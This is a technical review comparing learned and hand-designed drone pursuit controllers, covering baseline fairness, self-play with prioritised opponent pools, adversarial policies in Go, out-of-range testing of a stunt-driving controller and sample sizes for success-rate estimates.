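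The learned policy's success also depended on the approach angle. Most training episodes began with the target flying away from the pursuer. The policy succeeded in 83.3 percent of such tail chases but only 47.2 percent of approaches at 45 degrees. At that angle, it beat pure pursuit by 18 percentage points but did slightly worse than proportional navigation, which was the least sensitive to approach angle of the three.

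In a separate comparison, van Hamersveld and colleagues tested all three controllers on each stage of the training programme. Every controller succeeded almost every time in the first stage, and the learned policy's success rate then fell more slowly than the others'. The same happened with an idealised camera, so imperfect sensing does not fully explain the widening gap in this study. The policy had trained on every stage, so the result shows only that the gap can widen within the training range. Each stage also increased the target's speed and acceleration, the wind and other disturbances together, so the comparison does not show which change widened the gap.

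### Why a lead can grow and then shrink

The gap cannot keep widening as difficulty increases. It is small on easy tasks, where both controllers succeed almost every time, and zero on tasks so hard that no controller could succeed. Any lead must therefore appear at intermediate difficulty, and it cannot exceed the difference between the hand-designed baseline's success rate and the highest rate any controller could achieve.

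Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, found this pattern in a task without an opponent. They simulated a quadrotor with a rigid arm that had to catch a thrown ball. The catch was harder when the quadrotor had less time to reach the ball. One learned policy received the position of the arm's tip, while another received only the position of the quadrotor's centre of mass, as the hand-designed controller did.

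| Time available (s) | Learned, observes arm tip (%) | Learned, observes centre of mass (%) | Hand-designed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | 99 | 94 | 97 |
| 1.53 | 100 | 85 | 49 |
| 1.09 | 100 | 75 | 37 |
| 0.79 | 65 | 72 | 30 |

As the time shortened, the policy that observed the arm tip led the baseline by 2, 51, 63 and then 35 points. Testing only the three longer times would have shown a lead that kept growing. The policy with the same information as the baseline started 3 points behind, then led by 36, 38 and 42 points. Its lead was still growing at the shortest time, but it would also have to shrink if the time available approached zero.

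Kunapuli and colleagues link the lead to how each controller moves. The learned policies corrected large position errors faster, while the hand-designed controller settled more accurately on its destination when it had enough time. With less time, fast correction matters more and final accuracy matters less. A more agile evader could have the same effect by leaving the pursuer less time between a turn and a possible catch. Unlike an evader, however, a thrown ball follows a predictable path and cannot exploit a pursuer's habits.

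### One policy against several baselines

In Gavin and Bronz's three-against-one chases, whether the gap widens depends heavily on the baseline. The table compares three hand-designed teams with two learned ones. The combined rule adds repulsion from walls and team-mates to the fast-response rule. The narrowly trained team trained only against the potential-field evader, and the last column shows the strongest PFSP team.

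| Evader | Fast-response (%) | Potential field (%) | Combined rule (%) | Narrowly trained (%) | PFSP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field | 55.0 | 50.9 | 71.9 | 65.2 | 88.1 |
| Learned against scripted pursuers | 46.8 | 2.4 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 91.3 |
| Learned against the newest rivals | 18.2 | 8.9 | 64.7 | 23.0 | 93.3 |
| Learned by PFSP, velocity commands | 22.2 | 1.0 | 59.6 | 20.2 | 76.9 |
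| Learned by PFSP, thrust and rotation commands | 2.9 | 0.5 | 20.0 | 3.5 | 88.4 |

The combined rule, a simple hand-designed controller, caught the hardest evader in 20.0 percent of episodes, almost six times as often as the narrowly trained policy, which had learned in the same arena and caught it in 3.5 percent. The combined rule did better against all five evaders, including the one the policy had trained with.

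The same policy leads the fast-response rule by 10 percentage points against its training opponent, but against the other evaders the difference ranges from 3 points behind to 5 points ahead. The policy leads the potential-field team against every evader. That lead shrinks from 14 points against the training opponent to 3 points against the hardest evader, but grows from 0.6 to 2.0 in log-odds, because the policy's 3.5 percent success rate against the hardest evader is seven times the team's 0.5 percent. A paper that reported only one of these baselines could conclude that narrow training produces a policy worse than, similar to or better than a hand-written rule.

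The strongest PFSP team led the combined rule against every evader, by between 16 points (against the potential-field evader) and 68 points (against the hardest one). If evaders are ranked by how often the combined rule catches them, the lead mostly grows with difficulty. But that ranking favours finding a wider gap against harder evaders, because any fall in the rule's catch rate widens the gap unless the team's rate falls too. If evaders are ranked by the PFSP team's catch rate instead, the hardest becomes the one with velocity commands, against which the lead is only 17 points.

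A fair test of the claim would rank opponents by something independent of both controllers, such as their acceleration limit or their results against a third pursuer. Familiarity with the opponent also matters. The PFSP team's 68-point lead was against an evader produced by the same training method, the kind of evader the team had trained against. That lead shows how much better learning can do than a simple rule against a very skilled opponent of a familiar kind.

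### Whether the baselines were fair

The gap between a learned and a hand-designed controller can widen because the hand-designed one was poorly set up. Kunapuli and colleagues examined earlier comparisons of the two on quadrotors and found that they commonly favoured the learned controller in three ways. Researchers trained the learned controller to maximise the score used in the test but tuned the hand-designed one manually. They often tuned it while the drone hovered, then tested it on fast manoeuvres. When the drone had to follow a set path, they sometimes withheld information about the path ahead that the hand-designed controller was built to use.

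Kunapuli and colleagues removed these advantages by tuning the baseline automatically, using the same score, practice task and information as the policy. The remaining differences were small. On path-following tests scored out of 15, the policy averaged 14.2 and the baseline 13.4 with a plain quadrotor. With an arm attached, the policy averaged 13.6 and the baseline 13.8. The baseline in the ball-catching test was also tuned automatically, so the large gap there is more convincing than a gap over a hand-tuned controller would be.

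The pursuit studies did not equalise the effort in this way. Capelle trained the policy for up to a billion simulated steps on targets like those in the test, and tuned the flight controller beneath proportional navigation by hand. The policy also received several recent observations and an indication of how uncertain the target's estimated position was, which proportional navigation did not use. However, every episode started from conditions that suited proportional navigation, and its flight controller had an exact model of the drone and updated its commands five times as often as the policy.

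van Hamersveld and colleagues also tuned their baselines' flight controller by hand, but then chose the settings of the two pursuit rules by their success rates. They trained more than 120 policies, though they reported the one that had worked in real flight, which need not have been the best in simulation. An error in their simulator had made turning about twice as hard during training as it should have been. They corrected it before comparing the controllers but did not retrain the policy, so the comparison may understate what a learned policy could do.

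Walls had the largest measurable effect. Gavin and Bronz gave every pursuer the same information about the evader's position and velocity, but the fast-response rule ignores walls and team-mates. Adding repulsion from both raised its catch rate from 18.2 to 64.7 percent against the evader trained with the newest rivals, which cut the PFSP team's lead from 75 to 29 points. More than half of the original lead therefore came from an omission in the baseline unrelated to predicting the evader. Against the hardest evader, the same addition reduced the lead only from 86 to 68 points, so most of that lead has some other cause.

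The choice of hand-designed rule matters even when researchers test several. *AgilePE* (2026) studies pursuit between drones and counts keeping the opponent in the camera's view as success. It tested pure pursuit, proportional navigation and a rule that steers by the target's bearing in the image. The image-based rule did best against every group of learned evaders, so comparing a learned pursuer with only the other two would have exaggerated any lead or hidden a deficit.

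Capelle, van Hamersveld and colleagues, and Gavin and Bronz also did not test their policies against stronger methods used outside pursuit, such as controllers that repeatedly plan ahead using a model of the system. Their results therefore show how far learning can outperform simple rules, but not how it compares with hand-designed control in general. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys comparisons between learned policies and such planners. Most researchers found that the planners did better when an accurate model was available, though often only slightly. Some found that learning did better when the model was poor, but they had not tried hand-designed methods that allow for errors in the model. A chase falls between these cases, because engineers can model their own drone well but not the opponent's next decision.

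### When the gap widens, closes or reverses

The gap tends to widen when a harder opponent creates a problem that the learned policy can handle but the hand-designed rule ignores, such as keeping the target in view or avoiding walls. The one-against-one chases of Gavin and colleagues fit this explanation. In the small arena, where walls are always close, the learned pursuer beat the better of the two rules by 52 points against the potential-field evader, although it had never trained against that evader. In the large arena, it trailed the better rule by 35 points against the same type of evader.

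Those chases also show why difficulty and familiarity need separate tests. In the large arena, the learned pursuer trailed the better rule by 79 points against a hovering evader but led it by 17 points against the learned evader. Because the sign of the gap changes, the choice of scale can't explain the reversal. But the learned evader was both the harder opponent and the one the pursuer had trained with. Learning could help more against harder opponents, or difficulty could have no effect and the policy could do well only because the opponent was familiar.

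The ranking of learned and hand-designed controllers can reverse even without an opponent. Kunapuli and colleagues trained a policy and tuned a hand-designed controller in a simulator with simplified physics, then tested both with realistic motors. The policy averaged 2.9 out of 15 and the hand-designed controller 12.7. When both had been prepared with the realistic physics, the policy was slightly ahead, at 13.1 to 12.6. The hand-designed controller's built-in structure remained useful when the physics changed, but the policy was better only after training with the physics used in the test.

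The most relevant results for an opponent more agile than any in training come from Gaudet and from van Hamersveld and colleagues. Their policies kept their lead over hand-designed controllers when targets accelerated two and about four times as hard as in training, respectively. However, those targets followed scripts, and the fixed-wing policy fell behind when the change was in speed rather than acceleration. A lead that widens with one measure of difficulty is therefore poor evidence of how the policy will compare on another.

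## Whether training against more varied opponents helps

The pursuers that did worst against unfamiliar evaders had trained against a single scripted one. An obvious remedy is to make training more varied. Designers can vary the simulator's physics, introduce harder opponents in stages, let the opponent learn as well, or train the policy against a pool of past opponents. Each method adds a different kind of variety, so a policy can gain a lot from one and still be unprepared for the opponent it eventually meets.

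### Varying the physics

Domain randomisation draws the simulator's physical parameters, such as mass or motor strength, at random for each episode, so a policy cannot rely on exact values. Researchers usually use it to prepare a policy for a real machine that differs from the simulated one.

Capelle measured the benefits and drawbacks of varying a drone's parameters during training. He trained four policies for a racing drone with three-inch propellers, varying its parameters by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent around their measured values, with a different limit for each policy. Each policy then flew the same 1,000 simulated episodes on that drone and on a larger one with five-inch propellers, always with perfect sensing.

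| Variation in training (%) | Success on the training drone (%) | Average episode on the training drone (s) | Success on the larger drone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4 | 2.18 | 38.4 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 2.12 | 83.7 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 2.33 | 97.0 |
| 30 | 100.0 | 2.63 | 99.6 |

Nearly every episode on the training drone ended in an interception, so the average episode length there is close to the time to intercept. The first 10 percent of variation raised success on the larger drone by 45 percentage points without increasing that time. Going from 20 to 30 percent raised success by only 2.6 points and added 0.3 seconds. The policy trained with the most variation took 21 percent longer than the one trained without any. Capelle attributes this to more cautious flying, because a policy that has to work on many bodies cannot use the full abilities of any one of them.

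In the first four of eleven training stages, Capelle trained these policies with parameters drawn from wide ranges that covered both drones, then narrowed the ranges. The policy with no later variation had thus practised with bodies like the larger drone's, though only against slow targets, and it still failed on that drone in 61.6 percent of episodes. Some of the larger drone's coefficients are more than twice the smaller one's, well outside a 30 percent band. The later variation may have taught the policies to handle unfamiliar bodies, or it may only have preserved what they learned in the early stages. Training policies without the wide early ranges would show which explanation is correct.

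Only the pursuer's body varied between the four policies, while the targets kept the same limits. The experiment is good evidence that variation helps a policy cope with changes in its own hardware, but not that it helps against stronger opponents.

### Harder opponents in stages

A curriculum starts with easy opponents and moves on to harder ones as the policy improves. In the first four stages of Capelle's curriculum, the target moved slowly while the policy learned to fly. The next six raised the target's top speed from 7 to 27.5 m/s, and the last used the full range of targets. The policy had to reach a set success rate before each new stage. Capelle argues that without these stages, the full task would be almost impossible for an untrained policy to learn.

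A curriculum changes the order in which a policy faces its training opponents. It widens the range of opponents only by making hard ones learnable. Training can also end before the policy reaches the hardest opponents, as with the fixed-wing policy of van Hamersveld and colleagues, which never got past the ninth of its ten stages.

A policy that stops training against easy opponents may also forget how to handle them. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a racing drone on many tracks at once, instead of one after another, to avoid similar forgetting (*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*).

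Opponents are also hard to rank by difficulty, because difficulty depends on the setting. In the drone chases, for example, fast-response navigation caught the potential-field evader far more often in Gavin and colleagues' large arena than in their small one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses the opponent and the environment together for a similar reason.

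### Learning opponents and forgotten skills

Self-play doesn't require arranging opponents by difficulty, because the opponent gets harder to beat as it learns. The simplest version trains a policy only against its newest opponent. Two of the drone studies measured how much skill against older opponents a policy loses when trained this way.

In the 2025 version of their study, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues compared two six-stage training runs. The mixed run drew an older opponent three-quarters of the time, and the other always used the newest. The pursuer from the newest-only run caught a hovering evader in 99 percent of episodes after the third stage but in only 64 percent after the sixth. The pursuer from the mixed run still caught it in 98 percent after the sixth stage. Against a scripted evader that moves away from its pursuer, the final rates were 47 percent for the newest-only run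 and 81 percent for the mixed run.

*AgilePE*, which scores a pursuer by the share of time it keeps the evader in view, found a similar loss with further training. It tested pursuers from different points in a training run against an evader saved after 10,000 updates in the same run. The pursuer saved at the same point kept this evader in view 73 percent of the time, while the final pursuer, trained for some 20,000 more updates, did so 54 percent of the time. In a second run, the figure fell from 71 to 43 percent.

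Fictitious self-play trains a policy against frozen copies of past opponents, each drawn with equal probability. Many of these copies soon become too weak for the policy to learn anything from, so the prioritised version, PFSP, draws the hardest ones more often. Gavin and Bronz give each past opponent a weight of (1 − x)², where x is the current policy's win rate against it. The probability of drawing an opponent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

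Suppose the pool holds three evaders that the current pursuer beats 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, which add up to 1.07, so they make up about 1, 23 and 76 percent of the draws from the pool. Gavin and Bronz draw opponents from the pool for only half of the episodes and use the newest opponent for the other half. The three evaders would appear in about 0.5, 12 and 38 percent of all episodes, plus any in which one of them is the newest opponent.

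In their study, x is the time-dependent score described earlier. An evader scores 0.5 if the pursuers always catch it after five of the ten seconds. It gets the same score if they catch it instantly in half of all episodes and never in the rest.

The rule nearly stops practice against easy opponents, which is risky if skill against them fades. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues use a mixture in which 70 percent of draws choose among all opponents with equal probability. With that mixture, the easiest evader in the example would appear in 24 percent of draws instead of 1 percent.

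### How much a pool of past opponents adds

Gavin and Bronz provide the clearest test of PFSP. The table shows how often three of their teams caught each evader. The first and last teams both command thrust and rotation directly, so they differ mainly in the opponents they trained against.

| Evader | Newest rivals only (%) | PFSP, velocity commands (%) | PFSP, thrust and rotation commands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
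| Potential field | 69.3 | 59.0 | 88.1 |
| Learned against scripted pursuers | 62.5 | 70.8 | 91.3 |
| Learned against the newest rivals | 50.9 | 63.8 | 93.3 |
| Learned by PFSP, velocity commands | 49.4 | 67.2 | 76.9 |
| Learned by PFSP, thrust and rotation commands | 22.5 | 17.7 | 88.4 |

Training against opponents that learn helps even without a pool of opponents. The team trained against only the newest evader caught the potential-field evader slightly more often than the team trained against the potential-field evader itself (69.3 versus 65.2 percent), and it caught the hardest evader more than six times as often.

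Adding the pool raised the catch rate against every evader, by 19 to 66 percentage points. The strongest PFSP team's lowest catch rate was 76.9 percent, against an evader that crashed on its own in another 14.3 percent of episodes. Counting those crashes as successes raises the rate to 91.2 percent.

The hardest evader came from the strongest PFSP team's training scheme. That team did about as well against the other four evaders, which came from elsewhere, so its skill is not limited to evaders from its own training. But every other team found those four easier than the hardest one, so the study includes no evader that is both very strong and unrelated to the PFSP team's training.

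It also has no hovering evader, the opponent that exposed the worst weakness of self-play in the earlier one-against-one chases. Gavin and Bronz suggest that three pursuers suffer less from training only against the newest rival because they leave the evader fewer escape routes. If so, a pool of opponents could matter more when there is only one pursuer. They don't report how much results varied between repeated training runs, although chance in training alone is unlikely to explain a 66-point difference.

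### Opponents from other training runs

A stricter test uses opponents that a policy's own training did not produce. In the latest version of their study, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained pursuers and evaders with three ways of choosing opponents, running each three times: PFSP mixed with uniform sampling, uniform sampling alone, and only the newest opponents. They then matched each method's final policies against those of the other two. Their "balanced" score takes the lower of a method's win rates as pursuer and as evader in each run, so a method must do well in both roles to score highly.

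| Training method | Balanced score, standard start | Balanced score, 60 other starts |
|---|---|---|
| PFSP mixed with even draws | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Even draws from the pool | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Newest rivals only | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, which supports training against a pool of opponents that includes hard ones for one-against-one chases too. Every method scored lower when the drones started from other positions near the centre of the arena, so training against varied opponents evidently did not make the policies' performance independent of where a chase begins.

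The advantage of favouring hard opponents depended on how strongly the sampling favoured them. Most of the settings the researchers tried did at least as well, on average, as sampling opponents evenly. They chose their final setting partly by its results against the potential-field evader, so that evader is not a completely independent test of the policies, even though it took no part in training them.

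*AgilePE*, by contrast, found that plain self-play did best in both roles when results were averaged over the three groups of learned opponents. It compared plain self-play, even draws and PFSP, using the same number of training samples for each role and two runs per method, and tested policies against each other across runs and methods. PFSP pursuers did better than those trained with even draws against every group of learned evaders, and they also did better than plain self-play pursuers against evaders trained with a pool. PFSP pursuers kept evaders trained with even draws in view 77 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for pursuers trained with even draws and 68 percent for those from plain self-play. Plain self-play pursuers had the best average because of their results against evaders that had also trained by plain self-play.

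Evaders trained with plain self-play, however, did worst against a simple scripted pursuer, which kept them in view 12 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for evaders trained with even draws and 5 percent for PFSP evaders. This is what one would expect if plain self-play builds skill against current learned opponents while older skills fade.

The studies may disagree for several reasons. Practice against old opponents takes training time away from learning new tactics, so a pool may help only in longer runs. Keeping an opponent in view is also a different task from catching it. And with two runs per method, some of the differences in *AgilePE* are smaller than the variation between pairings. The 68 percent above, for instance, has a standard deviation of 12.5 points. The evidence that a pool helps is stronger for keeping old skills than for getting the best average result from a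 fixed amount of training.

### The price of breadth in drone racing

Lap times in drone racing give a cleaner measure of how much speed a policy gives up when it trains on more varied conditions. In the version Green and colleagues studied, a drone flies through a series of gates as fast as it can, without an opponent. A policy that trains on one track usually crashes on any other. Green and colleagues trained a general policy on many generated tracks at once, and it completed 69.8 percent of unseen tracks, compared with 2.4 percent for an earlier general method and none for single-track policies.

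On four tracks designed by people, the general policy was about 15 percent slower than policies trained separately for each track. The gap ranged from 9 percent on one track to 37 percent on another. The general policy also completed all four tracks with a real drone.

The policies trained on a single track seem to have memorised a path. Green and colleagues added a gate on the path that one of these policies already flew, so the policy did not need to change course. It cleared the new gate, then lost control and crashed. Another policy turned the wrong way on a new track because its training track began with a turn in that direction.

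More variety did not always help. Placing training gates at random, instead of along smooth paths that a drone could fly, halved the policy's combined score for success and speed. Replacing tracks at random during training was slightly worse than never replacing them, but replacing a track once the policy had stopped improving on it raised the score by 10 percent. The varied tasks therefore have to be ones the policy can still learn from.

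Adding memory to the network lowered the score by 13 percent. On a race track, the policy has no intentions to infer and already observes the next two gates, so a pursuer may still need memory to tell a pause from a hover.

A general policy can recover much of the lost speed when the task is known. With extra training on one track, it became at least as fast as a specialist after less than a quarter of the specialist's training iterations. A policy cannot be specialised in this way for an opponent that is unknown in advance.

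The loss in performance can also be smaller. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) trained a policy to race against another drone on four tracks, then tested it on new ones. It did only marginally worse than policies trained for the new tracks, and still beat a rival that predicts its opponent's path and plans around it. However, the new tracks were similar in kind to the old ones, as they were in the work of Green and colleagues, who state that they did not test new families of tracks, moving gates or unfamiliar obstacles.

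In pursuit tasks, training against varied opponents does not always make a policy worse against a particular one. Gavin and Bronz's PFSP-trained team outperformed the narrowly trained team even against the one evader the narrow team had specialised in. Practice against skilled opponents can evidently improve a policy's flying in general, and a specialist that trains only against a weak opponent never gets that practice.

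### Limits that self-play cannot exceed

Every evader in the training pool flies within the limits that the simulator sets, however large the pool is. Self-play can produce new tactics, such as a feint, a dive or a better-timed turn, but it can't raise an evader's top speed or maximum acceleration. In the two studies by Gavin and his co-authors, both sides have equal limits, so the pursuer never trained against an evader with a higher top speed or acceleration limit than its own.

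The PFSP team with velocity commands trained against evaders that also used these less agile commands. It caught such an evader in 67.2 percent of episodes, but caught a more agile evader, which controlled thrust and rotation directly, in only 17.7 percent. This suggests that training against a pool of less agile evaders may not prepare a team for a more agile one.

The 2025 version of the study by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues has a similar result. A pursuer using velocity commands caught an evader using direct control in 14 percent of episodes, while a pursuer using direct control caught an evader using velocity commands in 57 percent. Although the bodies were the same, policies with direct control reached 12.9 m/s in free flight, compared with 10.5 m/s for those with velocity commands.

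Neither comparison isolates the effect of facing an unfamiliar opponent, because the velocity commands also restricted the pursuers. Even with ideal training, they might have been unable to catch the more agile evader. The comparisons show only that training against a pool of less agile opponents does not guarantee success against a more agile one.

The direct way to prepare for physically stronger opponents is to include them in training. *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025), a study of pursuit on a flat map, draws the evader's speed in each training episode from a range of 0.1 to 4 times the pursuer's. If all ratios in that range are equally likely, the evader is faster in 77 percent of episodes. An evader twice as fast as the pursuer is therefore within the training range, but it would be far outside the range for the drone pursuers of Gavin and his co-authors.

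Such variation can conflict with a rule that favours hard opponents. Suppose the earlier pool of three evaders gains a fourth that no pursuer could catch. Its x is zero, so its weight is 1, and it takes up 48 percent of the draws. The sampling rule cannot distinguish an opponent that the policy has yet to master from one that no pursuer could catch. Green and colleagues' method of replacing tasks when progress stops would eventually drop the uncatchable evader, but it could also drop a catchable one that the policy was slow to learn.

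None of the self-play studies tested a policy against an evader with higher physical limits than any evader in its training pool, so it is unknown whether practice with varied strategies helps at all against such an evader.

### Opponents that win by odd play

Self-play can leave large gaps in what a policy can handle, even within the simulator's limits. In an early demonstration from 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues used simulated humanoid robots that had learned contests such as blocking and sumo through self-play. They froze a trained robot's policy and trained a new opponent only to beat it. Some of these opponents won by collapsing or moving strangely rather than by being better at the contest, which made the other robot lose its balance or go off course.

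The same approach worked against KataGo, a far stronger system. KataGo learned the board game Go mainly by playing itself, and it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the opponent won more than 97 percent of games. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent. Its main method was to lead KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, because KataGo wrongly evaluated the risk that such a group would be captured. The method also worked on other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

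KataGo had played an enormous number of games against strong opponents, yet never learned to handle a simple situation that such opponents seldom create. A pursuit policy that does well against skilled opponents may likewise fail against an unskilled but unusual one. The learned pursuer that could rarely catch a hovering drone is a mild example, although nobody had searched for that weakness.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of closing the gap:

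- KataGo's developer had added positions with ring-shaped groups to its training. The improved program resisted the original attack, but a new opponent won 91 percent of games against it with a different trick, using 6 percent as much computation as KataGo's training. Another won 56 percent with a larger ring against a still later version, even when that version searched very deeply before each move.
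- The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against them. The final program beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a newly trained attacker won 81 percent of games with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation.
- They replaced the program's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, which proved vulnerable to ring-shaped groups too. They concluded that self-play itself was a likely cause, since a program that plays only opponents like itself may stop exploring.

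The nine-round defence resembles training against a pool of past opponents, and its failure suggests caution about such pools in general. All of the attackers in those rounds used some version of the ring. The versions looked much alike to a human player, but learning to stop one did not reliably teach the program to stop the next. A pool can therefore contain many opponents but little variety. A pool from a single drone training run could likewise consist of many versions of a few evasive habits.

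More recent methods have reduced the problem without solving it. The 2026 work *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* measured how often a specially trained opponent could beat policies that several training methods had produced for a two-player game. One method, league training, uses a pool that includes opponents specialised in finding weaknesses. Another, policy-space response oracles, trains each new policy against a calculated mixture of earlier ones. Both generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. Even so, the specially trained opponent eventually won more than half of its games against the policies from every method.

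*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) also points out that an opponent rewarded only for lowering a policy's reward may sabotage the game for both sides when their interests are not exactly opposed. If the opponent finds a move that the policy cannot counter, the policy learns nothing from losing. This could happen in drone chases, because both drones lose reward when they collide. An evader trained only to lower the pursuer's reward could learn to ram it, which would teach the pursuer little about catching an evader that tries to survive. However, ramming could be a sensible tactic for a real intruder that does not need to survive, and a pool of evaders that all avoid collisions would not include it.

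## How to test a policy beyond its training range

Developers often test a learned controller under the same conditions and with the same score they used to train it. A 2026 study of stunt driving measured how misleading this can be. The task has no opponent, but the study's lessons about test design apply equally to a chase.

### A success rate that fell from 90 to 17 percent

In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025), in *ManeuverGPT*, had language models write the commands for each phase of the turn in a driving simulator. The models revised the commands using feedback after each attempt. A sedan finished within 10 degrees of a 180-degree turn in 90.11 percent of attempts, and a sports coupe did so in 70.57 percent. These rates came from the same attempts the models were learning from.

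In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a controller of this kind in 1,152 simulated trials. The original attempts all used dry asphalt and one starting condition. The new trials covered every combination of four types of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds at which the car begins to steer, three headings at which it begins to counter-steer, day or night, and three lengths of recording after the turn.

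The car finished within the same 10 degrees in only 215 trials (18.7 percent). To count as a success, it also had to be recoverable, meaning that it had almost stopped rotating and sliding by the last half-second of the manoeuvre. Twenty of the 215 trials failed this requirement, leaving 195 successes (16.9 percent). Almost all of the fall from 90.11 percent therefore came from the new test conditions rather than the stricter definition of success.

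However, the fall in the success rate exaggerates the effect of the outside world. The trials also varied the steering speed and counter-steering heading, which are the controller's own settings, so many of them tested a deliberately mistimed version of it. Six of the twelve combinations of these settings never succeeded, while the best succeeded in 54 of 96 trials. Every trial with the shortest wait failed, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Without those trials, the best combination succeeded in 54 of 72, or 75 percent. That figure is biased somewhat upward because the best combination was picked afterwards, but it is a fairer comparison with the original 90 percent.

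The validation was independent of the training conditions but not of the developers, because Arab worked on both studies.

### Designing the test

The first step is to state the training range. If the policy was trained through self-play, this requires a record of what its opponents did. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues kept such a record for their real flights. The evaders that their main pursuer caught reached peak speeds of up to 3.31 m/s, but an evader steered by a person never exceeded 1.76 m/s in the logged flights. The pursuer's three catches in three flights against a human pilot are therefore not evidence that it can catch an agile evader.

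The next step is to choose measures of difficulty that don't depend on the controllers being compared, such as the evader's top speed or acceleration relative to the pursuer's. For each way a J-turn can fail, Chandra Shekar and colleagues identified a measurement that would reveal the failure, a control decision that would cause it and a condition that would make that decision more likely. They also varied two conditions that should make no difference. The success rate was 16.8 percent by day and 17.0 percent at night, which is some reassurance that the test worked properly.

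Testers should first vary each measure alone, so that any change in the success rate has a clear cause, and then vary the measures together. In the J-turn trials, delaying the counter-steer helped when the car began to steer at 10 m/s, but at 6 m/s it prevented the car from completing the turn. Testing at only one of those speeds would have led to the wrong timing for the other.

Testing five levels of each of four physical limits takes 17 settings if one limit varies at a time, but 625 if all combinations are included. At 144 episodes per setting, the full grid needs 90,000 episodes, which is impractical with real drones but easy in simulation. Gavin and Bronz's simulation runs about 350,000 steps a second during training. At that speed, the grid would take less than five minutes even if every episode lasted 1,000 steps.

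When trials are expensive, a program can use earlier results to choose the next trial. Chandra Shekar and colleagues describe a search that starts at the extremes of each range, repeatedly halves the distance between a success and a failure, and then explores around the successes. When they replayed it on their recorded results, it used 631 of the 1,152 trials and found 181 of the 195 successes. It missed two combinations of settings where the controller only occasionally succeeded. Such a search could also miss a small group of failures in a mostly reliable policy, which would be more dangerous.

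Tests should keep increasing the opponent's agility until every controller fails. If they stop while one still succeeds, the results could omit a sudden drop in that controller's success rate just beyond the last setting. A lead over another controller that is still growing at that setting could also shrink later. Tests should also include opponents less agile than those in training, since a learned pursuer can fail to catch a hovering drone.

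A hand-designed controller should be run on the same episodes, to help show whether the task became harder or the policy became worse at it. Where possible, a policy trained specifically for each setting should be run on them too. Its success rate gives a lower bound on the best rate any controller could achieve. The policy under test and the hand-designed baseline must both stay fixed during the sweep. *Learning to Fly* (2026), a study of drones that keep a target in view, kept its learned policies fixed and did not retune its classical controllers for each condition. Retuning would instead measure how well an engineer who already knew the opponent could do.

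Finally, researchers should record how each failure happened, using categories and a definition of success that they chose in advance. In the J-turn study, the car turned too little in 666 trials and too far in 271, two problems that need opposite corrections. The simulator's built-in score obscured such differences. It counted any heading within 25 degrees of a half-turn as a success and included measurements taken after the manoeuvre had ended. The combination of settings with the highest success rate by this score, 54.2 percent, never completed the turn during the manoeuvre. The car typically stopped turning at about 158 degrees and coasted through the rest.

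A simulator can also misrepresent the physical cause of a failure. Chandra Shekar and colleagues performed two J-turns with a real car, which rotated 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the simulated average of 181.6. But the simulated sideways accelerations reached 4.9 g, more than tyres on asphalt can produce, so the simulator's headings were more trustworthy than its forces. Both real turns used settings predicted to be safe, so they don't confirm the simulator's predictions of failure.

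### How many episodes a test needs

A success rate from a limited number of episodes is only an estimate. If the episodes are independent, its 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed rate and n is the number of episodes. The fixed-wing policy of van Hamersveld and colleagues succeeded in 78 percent of 144 episodes against the hardest-accelerating targets, so that rate is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. The 3.5 percent that Gavin and Bronz measured over 10,000 episodes is uncertain by about 0.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes.

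This formula fails for small samples and extreme rates. After five catches in five flights, it gives a margin of zero. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests ways of generating robot policies with ten trials per task, uses the Wilson interval instead. Its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The table applies it to results from drone pursuit.

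| Result | Episodes or flights | 95 percent interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering evader, real drones: 5 catches | 5 | 57–100 |
| Evader trained with even draws, real drones: 2 catches | 5 | 12–77 |
| Hardest-accelerating targets, fixed-wing policy: 78% | 144 | 71–84 |
| Strongest evader, narrowly trained team: 3.5% | 10,000 | 3.2–3.9 |

A policy that never fails in testing may still fail later. If its true failure rate is f, the probability of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − f)ⁿ. This equals 5 percent when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. A policy that never fails in 20 episodes could still have a failure rate of about 15 percent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a slightly higher upper limit of 16.8 percent, because it allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at that end instead of 5 percent. Showing that a policy fails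 less than once in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure.

Comparing two policies takes more trials than many researchers run. According to *Physical AI*, each policy needs about 356 independent trials to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

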